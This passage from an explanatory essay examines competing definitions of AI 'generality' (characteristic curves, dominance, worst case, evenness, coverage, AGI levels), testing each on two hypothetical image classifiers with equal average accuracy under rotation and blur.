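Hernández-Orallo favours success on easy tasks because they take less effort. If a task's difficulty is the effort it takes, M is the agent's total effort, and a perfect step achieves its capability with the least effort possible. *I.G* compares two ways for a species to improve its abilities. It could master all tasks of difficulty 10 to 11, or become 10 percentage points better at tasks of difficulty 10 to 17.6. Both take 10.5 units of effort, but the first adds 1 to capability and the second adds only 0.76. If all difficulties are equally common and equally rewarding, evolution should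 favour the first.

High generality also makes an agent predictable. A perfectly general agent that solves a task also solves every easier one. So if two agents are perfectly general on the same scale, the more capable one solves everything the other does, and if they are equally capable, they solve exactly the same tasks. If two equally accurate classifiers get different photographs wrong, then on any scale that ranks the photographs by difficulty, at least one of them is less than perfectly general, though the theorem doesn't show which.

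### The measure applied to A and B

In the next table, difficulty is the severity level, from 0 to 4. The areas and moments come from the trapezoid rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines. The pooled rows average each system's accuracy under rotation and blur at each level.

| | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, A | 3.04 | 1.64 | 0.08 |
| Rotation, B | 2.40 | 1.62 | 0.31 |
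| Blur, A | 2.22 | 1.62 | 0.33 |
| Blur, B | 2.88 | 1.66 | 0.15 |
| Pooled, A | 2.63 | 1.68 | 0.22 |
| Pooled, B | 2.64 | 1.66 | 0.23 |

For example, B's accuracy under rotation is 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 at levels 0 to 4. The trapezoid rule counts the two end values at half weight, so the capability is 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.4. Multiplying each accuracy by its level gives 0, 0.7, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.6, so by the same rule M is 0.7 + 1.2 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 4.2. Then S² = 8.4 − 5.76 = 2.64, and γ = 1 − 2.64/(2.4 × 1.6) = 0.31.

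The systems nearly tie when their results are pooled across perturbations. Pooling still involves a choice of weights between dimensions, because it counts 45 degrees of rotation and 3 pixels of blur as equally difficult.

On each dimension alone, the measure gives the less robust system the higher score. Under rotation, B scores 0.31 and A scores 0.08, although A is more accurate at every angle above zero. Under blur, A loses more than half its accuracy but scores higher than B.

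This happens because the measure rewards a fall in accuracy as difficulty rises. If a severity curve is a straight line with mean accuracy m and a total drop of d from one end to the other, the integrals simplify to

γ = d / (6m(1 − m)).

A system that loses no accuracy has d = 0 and scores 0. For rotation, the formula gives 0.07 for A and 0.28 for B, slightly below the figures in the table because the trapezoid rule only approximates the moment. A classifier that was invariant to rotation, with 80% accuracy at every angle, would get the same score as an agent that succeeds at random on 80% of tasks whatever their difficulty. Among systems that start at 80% and decline in a straight line, the one that loses the least accuracy always scores lowest.

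Raw generality is no more helpful here. Under rotation, it is 0.61 for A and 0.62 for B, but integrating the straight lines exactly gives 0.61 and 0.60, which reverses the order.

### Reporting capability as well

A defender of the measure can reply that generality was meant to be read alongside capability. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separated the two because the term "general intelligence" mixes them. They contrast specialists who are very capable at a narrow set of tasks with a possible assistant that handles a wide range of simple tasks. On this view, A has higher capability under rotation and B has higher generality, and a user who reads both numbers won't choose B for the boat.

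This prevents the worst mistake but doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose A's developer altered it to give a wrong answer to every photograph rotated by 60 degrees. By the trapezoid rule, its capability would fall from 3.04 to 2.68, and its normalised generality would rise from 0.08 to 0.47. The sabotaged version would score higher than B on both measures. The original A is at least as accurate at every angle, yet someone who valued both capability and generality might see a trade-off between the two versions.

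The numbers make more sense as a measure of how well difficulty predicts success. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues read them this way in an analysis of ten rats that had to tell a new smell from up to 72 they had already met. Researchers often summarise this test by how many correct answers a rat gives in a row, as though its memory worked perfectly up to some limit and then failed. Most of the rats had nearly flat curves and therefore low generality. The number of smells did little to predict whether a rat would succeed, which casts doubt on a fixed limit.

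Similarly, A's 0.08 means that the angle of a photograph is of little use in predicting whether A will get it right. Counting this against A's generality would be strange, since most people would take insensitivity to the angle as a sign that A handles more situations.

### Whether severity is the right difficulty

A better defence is that rotation isn't a difficulty in the intended sense. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that a fully general agent covers all tasks up to an equivalent level of difficulty, determined by the resources the tasks require. An ordinary network does as much computation on a photograph rotated by 60 degrees as on an upright one. If its layers also make it invariant to rotation, the tilted photograph is no harder for it in any sense, and the argument that success on easier tasks takes fewer resources doesn't apply.

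Rotation also has no level beyond which images are always hard. A perfect step needs a point beyond which the classifier always fails. Enough blur makes any classifier fail, so every classifier's curve would fall over a wide enough range of blur. But a photograph turned far enough is upright again, so a rotation-invariant classifier has a flat curve however wide the range.

The scale is also wrong at its easy end. The 2021 paper recommends including some problems easy enough for every agent to solve and some too hard for any agent. A and B both get 20% of the upright photographs wrong, even though these are at level 0, which is meant to represent no difficulty. Something other than rotation must make the misclassified photographs hard, such as a small object or a cluttered background.

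Suppose someone sorted the upright photographs into five equal groups by clutter, and A's accuracy in the groups was 100%, 95%, 90%, 70% and 45%. Its average would still be 80%, but its normalised generality on this scale would be 0.67. A would look much more general because clutter, unlike rotation, predicts its mistakes. The table for A and B doesn't include clutter, so it can't show which system would score higher on this scale.

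One could also correct the easy end by testing each system only on photographs it gets right when they are upright. If no photograph goes from wrong to right under rotation, A's accuracy on this set would fall from 100% to 90% over the five levels, and B's from 100% to 50%. Raw generality would then be higher for A (1.47, against 0.82 for B), but normalised generality would be higher for B (0.50, against 0.39 for A). The normalised version compares each system's spread with that of a flat curve of equal capability, which is a very strict comparison for a system like A that is nearly perfect at every level.

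Since A and B share the same scale of angles, there is little need to normalise, and raw generality gives the more sensible order. But it isn't a reliable measure of robustness either. A third system whose accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 0% would have a raw generality of 1.00 and rank above B, even though it would be less accurate than B at every angle above zero.

In real data, the choice of difficulty measure can change which program counts as most general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species by the size of their petals and sepals. They first counted a flower as difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. By this measure, the most general program was a decision tree, which asks a series of questions about each flower, with a statistical rule at the end of each branch. They then analysed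 the same answers again, measuring difficulty by the number of questions a tree needed to classify the flower. This time the most general program was a support vector machine, which draws boundaries between the species.

The measure works best with a convincing scale of difficulty that was not designed around the systems under test. One example is letter series, where the task is to continue a sequence such as a, c, e, g. The researchers rated the difficulty of each series theoretically, by combining the length of a program that produces it with the program's running time. Two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the 48 people tested. They solved some hard series of the kind they were built for but failed on simple ones of other kinds, a pattern that an average score would have hidden.

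Even there, the measure could be misleading. Most programs that gave the same letter as every answer had low generality, as they should, but the one that always answered "a" did not, because "a" happened to be the right answer to a few of the easy series.

### People, macaques and networks

The 2021 paper analyses object recognition, which is closer to the case of A and B than letter series are. The data come from an experiment that Rajalingham and colleagues published in 2018, comparing people, rhesus macaques and six convolutional networks. Each trial showed a distorted image of an object, such as a zebra, for a tenth of a second, followed by undistorted images of two objects, such as a zebra and a dromedary. The participant had to choose the one that matched.

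Hernández-Orallo and colleagues combined four attributes of the distortion into a single difficulty for each image. They drew a characteristic curve for each of the eight groups, using 240 results per group. Humans had the highest capability and generality, followed on both by a version of GoogLeNet, one of the networks. Across the groups, the correlation between capability and normalised generality was 0.92.

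Better recognition and greater generality went together here, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues warn that the experiment itself might have produced the correlation. The images covered only a small range of difficulty. The results were averages over groups rather than single right or wrong answers, and the groups differed greatly in size, with 1,472 people and five macaques. The correlation also rests on only eight points, and the networks are from 2018 or earlier, so the result is not evidence about current models.

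The straight-line formula helps explain how a narrow range could have this effect. If every group's accuracy fell to 50% on the hardest images, a group could gain capability only by doing better on the easier ones, which would make its curve steeper. A group that started at 70% would have a normalised generality of 0.14, and one that started at 90% would have 0.32. A and B instead share the easy end of the curve and differ at the hard end, so for them higher capability within a dimension comes with lower generality. The sign of the correlation can therefore depend on where the curves meet.

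The paper's other tests fit the view that no general law connects the two quantities. Their correlation was 0.03 for 496 people solving 23 mazes and 0.36 for 48 people continuing letter series. It was negative for iris flower classifiers when similarity to other species defined the difficulty.

The results on the easiest images are more informative. People and macaques always scored above 0.6 on these, while each of the six networks scored below 0.6 on some. The measure should detect systems that fail on easy tasks while succeeding on harder ones. However, the single scale doesn't show which kind of distortion caused the failures. If a network was especially sensitive to one of the four attributes, it would fail on some images rated easy on the combined scale because the other three were mild. The network would look less general, but a developer would need a separate curve for each attribute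 to know what to improve.

### Generality as average performance

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should evaluate language models by their generality rather than their intelligence. They consider intelligence too poorly defined to be a useful measure, and note that models which score higher on puzzles meant to test it aren't always the ones people prefer or the ones that do better on practical tasks. Their paper draws on the 2021 work but gives two different definitions of generality.

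The first is simply average performance over the tasks in some environment:

E(M) = average of f_M(t), with each task t drawn from a distribution Q,

where f_M(t) is the performance of model M on task t. On this definition, A and B are equally general if Q consists of the unaltered photographs, and also if it gives the eight altered conditions equal weight. If Q favours rotation, A becomes more general.

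Dhar and colleagues see an advantage in this definition because it needs no fixed list of tasks. They illustrate it with three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains for only two of the sports and fails at the third, while the engineer who aims for good average performance over all three succeeds. But someone must still decide how common each sport is. For A and B, choosing Q means choosing the weights for rotation and blur, so the definition does not solve the problem of how to weight them.

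Dhar and colleagues then give a reason to reject the average. They say we can't regard two systems with equal means as equivalent if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, so a meaningful evaluation must depend on the shape of the characteristic curve. This objection seems right, and it applies to their own first definition.

To measure the shape, they define generality again, as the reciprocal of a spread. They describe this as following the 2021 paper, but the formula is different:

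S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh,

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves. This measures how far the solved tasks lie from their own average difficulty, whereas the 2021 formula measures how far the curve is from a perfect step.

For a perfect step at C, h̄ is C/2 and the integral is C³/12. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 has S² = 0.67 and a generality of 1.22, while one that solves everything up to difficulty 5 has S² = 10.4 and a generality of 0.31. The 2021 formula gives both a spread of zero. With the new formula, a model that learns to solve harder tasks becomes less general, even if it still solves all the easy ones.

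The formula's result also doesn't depend on where on the scale the successes lie. A model that solves everything between difficulties 3 and 5, and nothing easier, gets the same 1.22 as the one that solves everything up to 2. Dhar and colleagues interpret a small spread as success concentrated on the easier tasks, followed by a clean decline, but the formula can't support that interpretation. Dividing by the area to get an ordinary variance wouldn't help, because a perfect step would then have a variance of C²/12.

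Under rotation, A has a generality of 0.47 and B has 0.54. B again ranks higher, partly because it solves fewer of the strongly rotated photographs, so its successes cover a narrower range of angles.

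## Other definitions of "more general", tested on the tied systems

On each dimension, difficulty-based generality gave the higher score to the less robust system. Other definitions use only the accuracies in the eight altered conditions, not difficulty. The table lists each system's accuracies in per cent from best to worst, so a column no longer stands for a particular angle or blur width.

| | Best | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | Worst |
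|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 76 | 74 | 72 | 66 | 54 | 44 | 36 |
| B | 76 | 72 | 70 | 68 | 64 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

Both rows add up to 500, since the systems tie on average. A is ahead in the first five columns and B in the last three.

### Dominance

On this definition, one system is more general than another if it dominates the other. A does better under rotation and B does better under blur, so neither counts as more general.

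This follows from the averages alone, because a dominant system always has a higher average over the conditions tested, and A and B have the same average. Dominance can therefore separate two systems that tie on clean photographs only if their averages on the altered photographs differ.

Dominance needs no weights or scale of severity, but it leaves many pairs unranked. If a coin toss decided which of two systems did better on each dimension, one system would win on both of two dimensions half the time, but on all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions only once in 16,384 tries. Dominance is more common in practice because real results are correlated, but each added dimension is still another on which the weaker system might do better.

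### The worst case

Someone who can't predict what a camera will encounter may care most about the lowest accuracy in any condition. By that standard B is more general. Its lowest accuracy is 40%, at 60 degrees of rotation, while A's is 36%, at a blur of 4 pixels. *MultiRobustBench* (2023), a benchmark for defences against adversarial attacks, has separate leaderboards for average and worst-case results over nine types of attack at 20 strengths.

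An advantage of the worst case over an average is that it doesn't depend on how the tester counts dimensions. Listing the same blur three times doesn't change the lowest accuracy. But the worst case depends heavily on the range of severities tested. If the blur test had stopped at 3 pixels, A's lowest accuracy would be 44% and B's would still be 40%, so A would count as more general.

The definition also uses only one condition. If A's accuracy rose to 100% in the other seven, B would still rank higher. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) says that a score based on a system's weakest domain is often too sparse to be practical, because it changes only when that domain improves.

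Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, a theoretical preprint, takes the worst case separately within each family of tests. The score of a system π on family f is

F_f(π) = inf F(π, 𝓑), over all test batteries 𝓑 in that family,

where "inf" means the greatest lower bound, which for a finite list is just the lowest score. If rotation and blur are the families and each severity is a battery, A scores 72 and 36, and B scores 40 and 64. Neither system is ahead on both, so they are unranked again.

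To turn such scores into levels, Chojecki sets a threshold for each family. A system reaches a level only if it passes every threshold and keeps passing when the tests change in controlled ways. If the threshold is 38% for both families, B passes and A fails, but the result reverses if the thresholds are 70% for rotation and 30% for blur. The thresholds therefore have much the same effect as weights, and the tester has to justify them in the same way.

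A stricter version of the worst case looks at each photograph separately. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of evaluation methods, give formulas for average and worst-case success:

average success = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σₘ sᵢₘ

worst-case success = (1/N) Σᵢ minₘ sᵢₘ

N is the number of tasks, M is the number of perturbations, and sᵢₘ is 1 if the system succeeds at task i under perturbation m and 0 if it fails. If each photograph is a task, A and B both score 62.5% on the first formula. The second formula counts only photographs that a system gets right in all eight conditions.

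The accuracies limit worst-case success to a range but don't determine it. Suppose a system that gets a photograph wrong at one severity also gets it wrong at every higher severity. A is then right at every angle on 72% of the photographs and at every blur width on 36%. Its worst-case success is the overlap of these two groups, which is at least 72 + 36 − 100 = 8% of the photographs and at most 36%. By the same reasoning, B's is between 4% and 40%, so either system could be ahead.

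The ranking of real networks can change when the test requires success under several perturbations at once. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports an example with CIFAR-10 networks. Under attacks that limit the total change to the picture, one network was right on 54.0% of pictures and another on 53.0%. When a picture counted only if the network withstood every type of attack, the first scored 40.6% and the second 47.0%.

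### Evenness

Under the evenness definition, a system is more general if its average accuracy varies less between dimensions. A averages 75% under rotation and 50% under blur, a gap of 25 points. B averages 55% and 70%, a gap of 15 points, so B counts as more general.

This fits the ordinary idea that a specialist is good at one thing and poor at others. Evenness also helps someone who knows only a system's average, because the average is then closer to its score on each dimension. Both systems average 62.5%, but A's score on each dimension differs from that average by 12.5 points, while B's differs by only 7.5.

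However, like low variance, evenness can favour a uniformly poor system. A classifier that was right on 40% of photographs in every condition would have no gap, so it would rank above both A and B, even though B is at least as accurate in every condition and more accurate in some. A would also count as less general if it became more accurate under rotation and stayed the same under blur.

A better approach rewards evenness and accuracy together. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* uses generalised means, which combine n scores x₁ to xₙ as

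((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

The exponent p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lower values give the weakest scores more influence, and as p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its result approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The table applies the formula to the two dimension averages.

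| Exponent p | Type of mean | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary average | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 0 | Geometric | 61.2 | 62.0 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 60.0 | 61.6 |
| Falling without limit | Lowest score | 50.0 | 55.0 |

B leads at every exponent below 1. B would also lead if we used all eight conditions instead of the two averages, because the totals are equal and A's figures are more spread out. The classifier with 40% everywhere scores 40 at every exponent, so it no longer wins.

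In this form, evenness gives the most convincing argument for calling B more general. The argument depends on the assumption that a point of accuracy is worth more where a system is weak than where it is strong. That is reasonable for someone who might meet either perturbation, but a user on the rolling boat, who mostly meets rotation, has no reason to accept it. The result still depends on how the tester counts dimensions. If the tester lists clockwise and anticlockwise rotation separately, with the same accuracy for each, A has the higher harmonic mean, at 64.3 to B's 59.2.

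### Coverage

Coverage is the number of conditions in which a system's accuracy reaches some threshold. At a threshold of 70%, A covers four conditions and B covers three, so A is more general. Lowering the threshold to 60% makes B more general, with six conditions to A's five.

The ranked accuracies show that A's coverage is at least as high as B's at thresholds above 60%, and no higher than B's at thresholds of 64% or below. Each system's coverage, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 100%, is five of the eight conditions, or 62.5%, which is the same as its average accuracy. So when two systems have the same average accuracy, one can have higher coverage at some thresholds only if the other has higher coverage at others.

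Coverage is probably the closest of these definitions to the everyday meaning of "general", since it measures how many situations a system can handle. It suits uses that have a minimum standard. If a harbour authority needs a classifier to be right at least 70% of the time, 65% is no more useful to it than 40%.

But small measurement errors can change the count. B's accuracy at 15 degrees is exactly 70%, and with 1,000 photographs the 95% interval extends 2.8 points on either side, so B may cover two conditions at this threshold instead of three. The count also depends on the spacing of the tests. If the tester measured rotation every 7.5 degrees and accuracy followed a straight line between the existing points, A would also lead at the 60% threshold, by nine conditions to eight.

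#### Coverage as the size of a domain

He, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEAR*, define generality for hypotheses instead of AI systems. Their framework tests how well language models think up explanations for a set of observations. If hypothesis f₁ makes predictions for inputs in a domain D₁, and f₂ for inputs in D₂, then f₁ is more general when

M(D₁) > M(D₂),

where M measures the size of a set. For example, suppose we observe that the inputs 1, 10 and 100 all give the output 1. A table that stores these three pairs fits the observations but predicts nothing else. "Reverse the digits" also fits and works for every whole number. "Divide the number by itself" works for every number except 0, and "always answer 1" works for every number. He and colleagues rank the four in that order, from least to most general.

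Their example also shows that large domains are hard to compare. They measure size by the number of elements, but removing 0 from the real numbers doesn't change that number, so the last two hypotheses should tie. We could instead call one domain larger if it contains the other, but then "reverse the digits" and "divide the number by itself" can't be ranked, because only the first works for 0. Dominance leaves pairs unranked for the same reason.

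A classifier gives a label to any picture, so in this sense A and B have the same domain, as does a program that always answers "cat". To compare them, we would have to count only the conditions in which they are right often enough, and that count is their coverage. He and colleagues make their comparison manageable by choosing a sample of inputs in advance and using it for every hypothesis. The eight conditions serve as that sample for A and B.

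#### Coverage as a minimum level across most tasks

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, propose levels for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they describe as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. They define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. A system's rating is the level it reaches or exceeds on most tasks. For instance, a "Competent AGI" must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some.

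If we treat the eight conditions as tasks and use accuracy instead of percentiles, the ranking depends on how many conditions count as "most". A reaches 66% accuracy in at least five conditions and B reaches 64%, so A ranks higher if five is enough. If six are required, B ranks higher, at 60% to A's 54%.

Morris and colleagues deliberately leave the required share open. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%, because people also perform unevenly and we still consider them generally intelligent. With seven of the eight conditions required, B leads 50% to 44%. Their view therefore seems to favour B, although they wrote about varied cognitive tasks, not blur.

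### Usefulness to a particular person

Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2023), in *Your Prompt is My Command*, argue that a system people control through prompts is only as general as it is effective for a given user. They call this human-centred generality and write it as

V_h(M) = Σ P(t | h) · P(p | t, h, M) · v_h(M, t, p),

with the sum taken over tasks t and prompts p. P(t | h) is how likely user h is to need the task, P(p | t, h, M) is how likely the user is to give system M that prompt for it, and v_h is how useful the result is, after costs such as the effort of checking it.

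If a correct label is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the formula reduces to the weighted averages that favoured A on the boat and B on the pole. But it also allows for users who change how they work once they know a system's weaknesses. On the pole, A was right on 61.5% of photographs and B on 71.5%. Suppose A's user learns to clean the lens, which cuts the share of blurred photographs from 60% to 20% and leaves 10% tilted and 70% neither. A is then right on

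0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 75 + 0.7 × 80 = 73.5%,

and overtakes B, provided the cleaning costs the equivalent of less than 2 points. B's user could clean the lens too, but would gain less from it.

Schellaert and colleagues say that one purpose of the formula is to make the chosen distribution explicit. Anyone who disagrees can see which probabilities to dispute. The formula is less successful as a measure of generality, because their verbal definition requires a system to help with a wide range of tasks relevant to the user, but the formula has no term for range. A pocket calculator might get the highest score for someone who only ever adds up numbers. Few people would call the calculator general because of that score, which measures how useful it is to that person.

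### Whether robustness is generality at all

All these definitions treat a rotated or blurred photograph as one more situation for a system to handle. A critic could object that generality concerns the variety of tasks a system can perform, and that a perturbation by definition leaves the task unchanged. A classifier that could label photographs at every angle and any reasonable blur would still be unable to translate a sentence or plan a journey.

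Much of the literature supports the critic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose AI as able to perform a variety of tasks instead of specialised for one function. Morris and colleagues class a system as narrow if it performs a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, however well. They count AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as superhuman but narrow. By their definition, A and B would both be narrow too.

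Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that the choice between "narrow" and "general" is too coarse. They propose six levels:

| Level | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain |
| G.1 | One specific task, such as a single game |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks, such as board games |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different abilities |
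| G.4 | Most domains of human cognitive tasks |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place the Go program AlphaGo at G.1 and Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, because driving combines several related tasks. A car that coped better with fog would presumably stay at G.2. A and B both label everyday photographs, so they would probably both be at G.1. With only six levels, the scale also produces many ties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put ChatGPT-3.5 and the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet both at G.3, even though Claude could also use software tools.

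Counting tasks also requires judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats models that predict structures for diverse classes of molecules as general-purpose because developers can adapt them to various tasks. Structure prediction can count as one task or many, depending on how finely we divide it, just as the four blurs in ImageNet-C can count as one perturbation or four.

#### Local, broad and extreme generalisation

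Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, gives the critic a more precise vocabulary. He defines generalisation as the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from earlier ones, and distinguishes three degrees of it:

- Local generalisation, which he also calls robustness, is handling new cases from a known distribution, for one task or a well-defined set of tasks, after training on plenty of examples. It includes tolerance to perturbations that someone anticipated.
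- Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is handling a wide category of related tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. An example is a robot that can enter an unfamiliar kitchen and make coffee.
- Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones. Chollet reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation across the range of tasks that people can face.

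In these terms, A and B differ in robustness, but their results give no evidence about flexibility or generality. Chollet's example of local generalisation is a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs.

Rotation by 60 degrees doesn't fit the local category perfectly, however. If A's training photographs were all upright, a steeply tilted one doesn't come from a distribution it knows. Handling that photograph isn't evidence of broad generalisation either, because the task is the same. Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developer as well. A's lead is better evidence that A can cope with the unexpected if its developer never prepared it for tilting, but a severity curve can't show whether the developer did.

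#### Why robustness still matters to breadth

Robustness to rotation can determine how many tasks a system can really perform, though the critic is right that it doesn't add a task. Suppose a vision-language model can do ten things with a photograph, such as reading a meter or counting people, and is right 80% of the time on each when the photograph is sharp and upright. If only three of these stay above 70% after a tilt of 15 degrees, the model can do three tasks for a user with a tilted camera, and a developer's claim of ten applies only to good photographs.

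Morris and colleagues similarly argue that a language model that can write code, but not reliably correct code, does not yet perform well enough for its breadth to count in full. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) treats generality as a composite that involves robustness, breadth, adaptation, transfer and limits on resources. Even Chollet puts robustness on the same spectrum as generality, at the lower end.

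So failure under small changes limits any claim that a system is broad, but success doesn't establish that it is. A and B each perform a single task, so "more robust to rotation" and "more robust to blur" describe their differences more accurately than "more general". The comparison would be more direct evidence about generality if both systems performed many tasks and someone measured how many each could still perform under each perturbation.

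### There is no complete list of perturbations

We can't avoid choosing conditions by testing all of them, because there is no complete list. Photographs can also suffer from fog, rain, glare, scratches, compression or a thumb over the lens, and from any combination of these. Morris and colleagues similarly say that nobody can list every task a sufficiently general system could do.

This is also a problem in principle, because an average over an infinite list can depend on its order. Suppose infinitely many perturbations affect A and B as rotation does, and infinitely many affect them as blur does. If the tester alternates between the two kinds, both systems average 62.5%, however long the test continues. If the tester takes two like rotation for every one like blur, A's average approaches 66.7% and B's approaches 60%. Both tests would eventually include every perturbation on the list, so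 defining the average as "over all perturbations" doesn't determine which result is right.

Counting the conditions each system passes doesn't help, since both could pass infinitely many. Comparing worst cases might not separate them either, because a long enough search would probably find some legitimate change that makes each system fail almost completely. Dominance is still well defined over an endless list of conditions, but although a single condition could refute it, no finite test could confirm it.

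Chojecki offers a partial answer. If a system's score can't change much between similar tests, a limited number of tests tells us roughly how it would do on the rest. In symbols,

|Φ(𝓑) − Φ(𝓑ᵢ)| ≤ L · d(𝓑, 𝓑ᵢ),

where Φ is the system's score, 𝓑 is an untested battery, 𝓑ᵢ is a tested one, d is the distance between them and L is the fastest rate at which the score can change.

This works well within one dimension, though the tester has to assume a maximum rate of change. Suppose B's accuracy can't change by more than 1 point per degree of rotation. If it is 70% at 15 degrees and 60% at 30, then at 22.5 degrees it must be within 7.5 points of both, or between 62.5% and 67.5%. The method doesn't help with other dimensions, and the list of those is open-ended even when each has a limited range. With fog, for example, nobody knows how far it is from 30 degrees of rotation, or how quickly B's accuracy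 changes in between.

Other proposals accept that the list will always be incomplete. Morris and colleagues recommend a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. They argue that once a system passes most of the tasks, including the new ones, any undiscovered failures will be too unusual to matter in practice. That is plausible if the testers look hard for failures, but a long list of similar tests could give false confidence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the same framework, proposes a taxonomy of human cognition to guide the choice of tests, because existing efforts don't cover the full range of human abilities. A similar approach for photographs would be to test systems on changes that people often encounter and that don't stop them from recognizing what is shown.

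### The lack of a formal theory

Another objection, made on the page *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* on the website If Anyone Builds It, is that nobody yet understands generality well enough to define it. The page describes a more general intelligence as one that can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but adds that there is no mature formal theory and no agreed way to quantify environments or challenges.

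Formal definitions of generality exist. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which covers every environment a computer could simulate. But no computer can run AIXI, so it is a theoretical benchmark and can't rank real systems such as A and B.

If Anyone Builds It suggests judging generality by how much a system learns instead of how much it knows. In one of its examples, Alice and Beth are new to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual journeys, but Beth can find her way to new places. So two drivers could do equally well on the usual routes but differ greatly elsewhere, much as A and B do once the photographs change.

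A tester could apply this to A and B by training both on the same 500 foggy photographs and comparing how much each improved. Either system might improve more, and their severity curves wouldn't show which. The result would also depend on the perturbation and the number of examples, so judging systems by how well they learn still requires choosing a test.

The lack of a satisfactory theory of generality is a good reason not to treat any one of these definitions as the correct one. We can still make narrower comparisons that don't depend on such a theory, such as that B's lowest accuracy is 4 points above A's.

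### What a checkable claim must name

"A is more general than B" isn't specific enough to test. *The Relativity of AGI* defines AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget of resources. A claim about A and B needs similar details:

- the dimensions, such as rotation and Gaussian blur
- the range of severities and the steps within it, such as 15 to 60 degrees in steps of 15
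- the criterion, such as lowest accuracy or coverage, with its threshold if it has one
- the weights of the dimensions and severities, if the criterion combines them

The claim should also identify the photographs and the computation allowed for each one, since voting over rotated copies might change B's accuracy.

When the same 1,000 photographs are rotated by 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees or blurred by 1, 2, 3 or 4 pixels, B has the higher minimum accuracy, and A is at least 70% accurate in more conditions. These claims don't contradict each other, and with these details another tester could check both.

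The tester should settle details such as the coverage threshold before seeing the results. Otherwise, someone who wanted A to win could choose 70%, and someone who preferred B could choose 60%. The same applies to later changes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the levels proposed by Morris and colleagues with making generality explicit, but notes that there is no established procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. If a tester later adds fog to the comparison of A and B, the result is a new claim about three dimensions, and the earlier claim about rotation and blur still stands.
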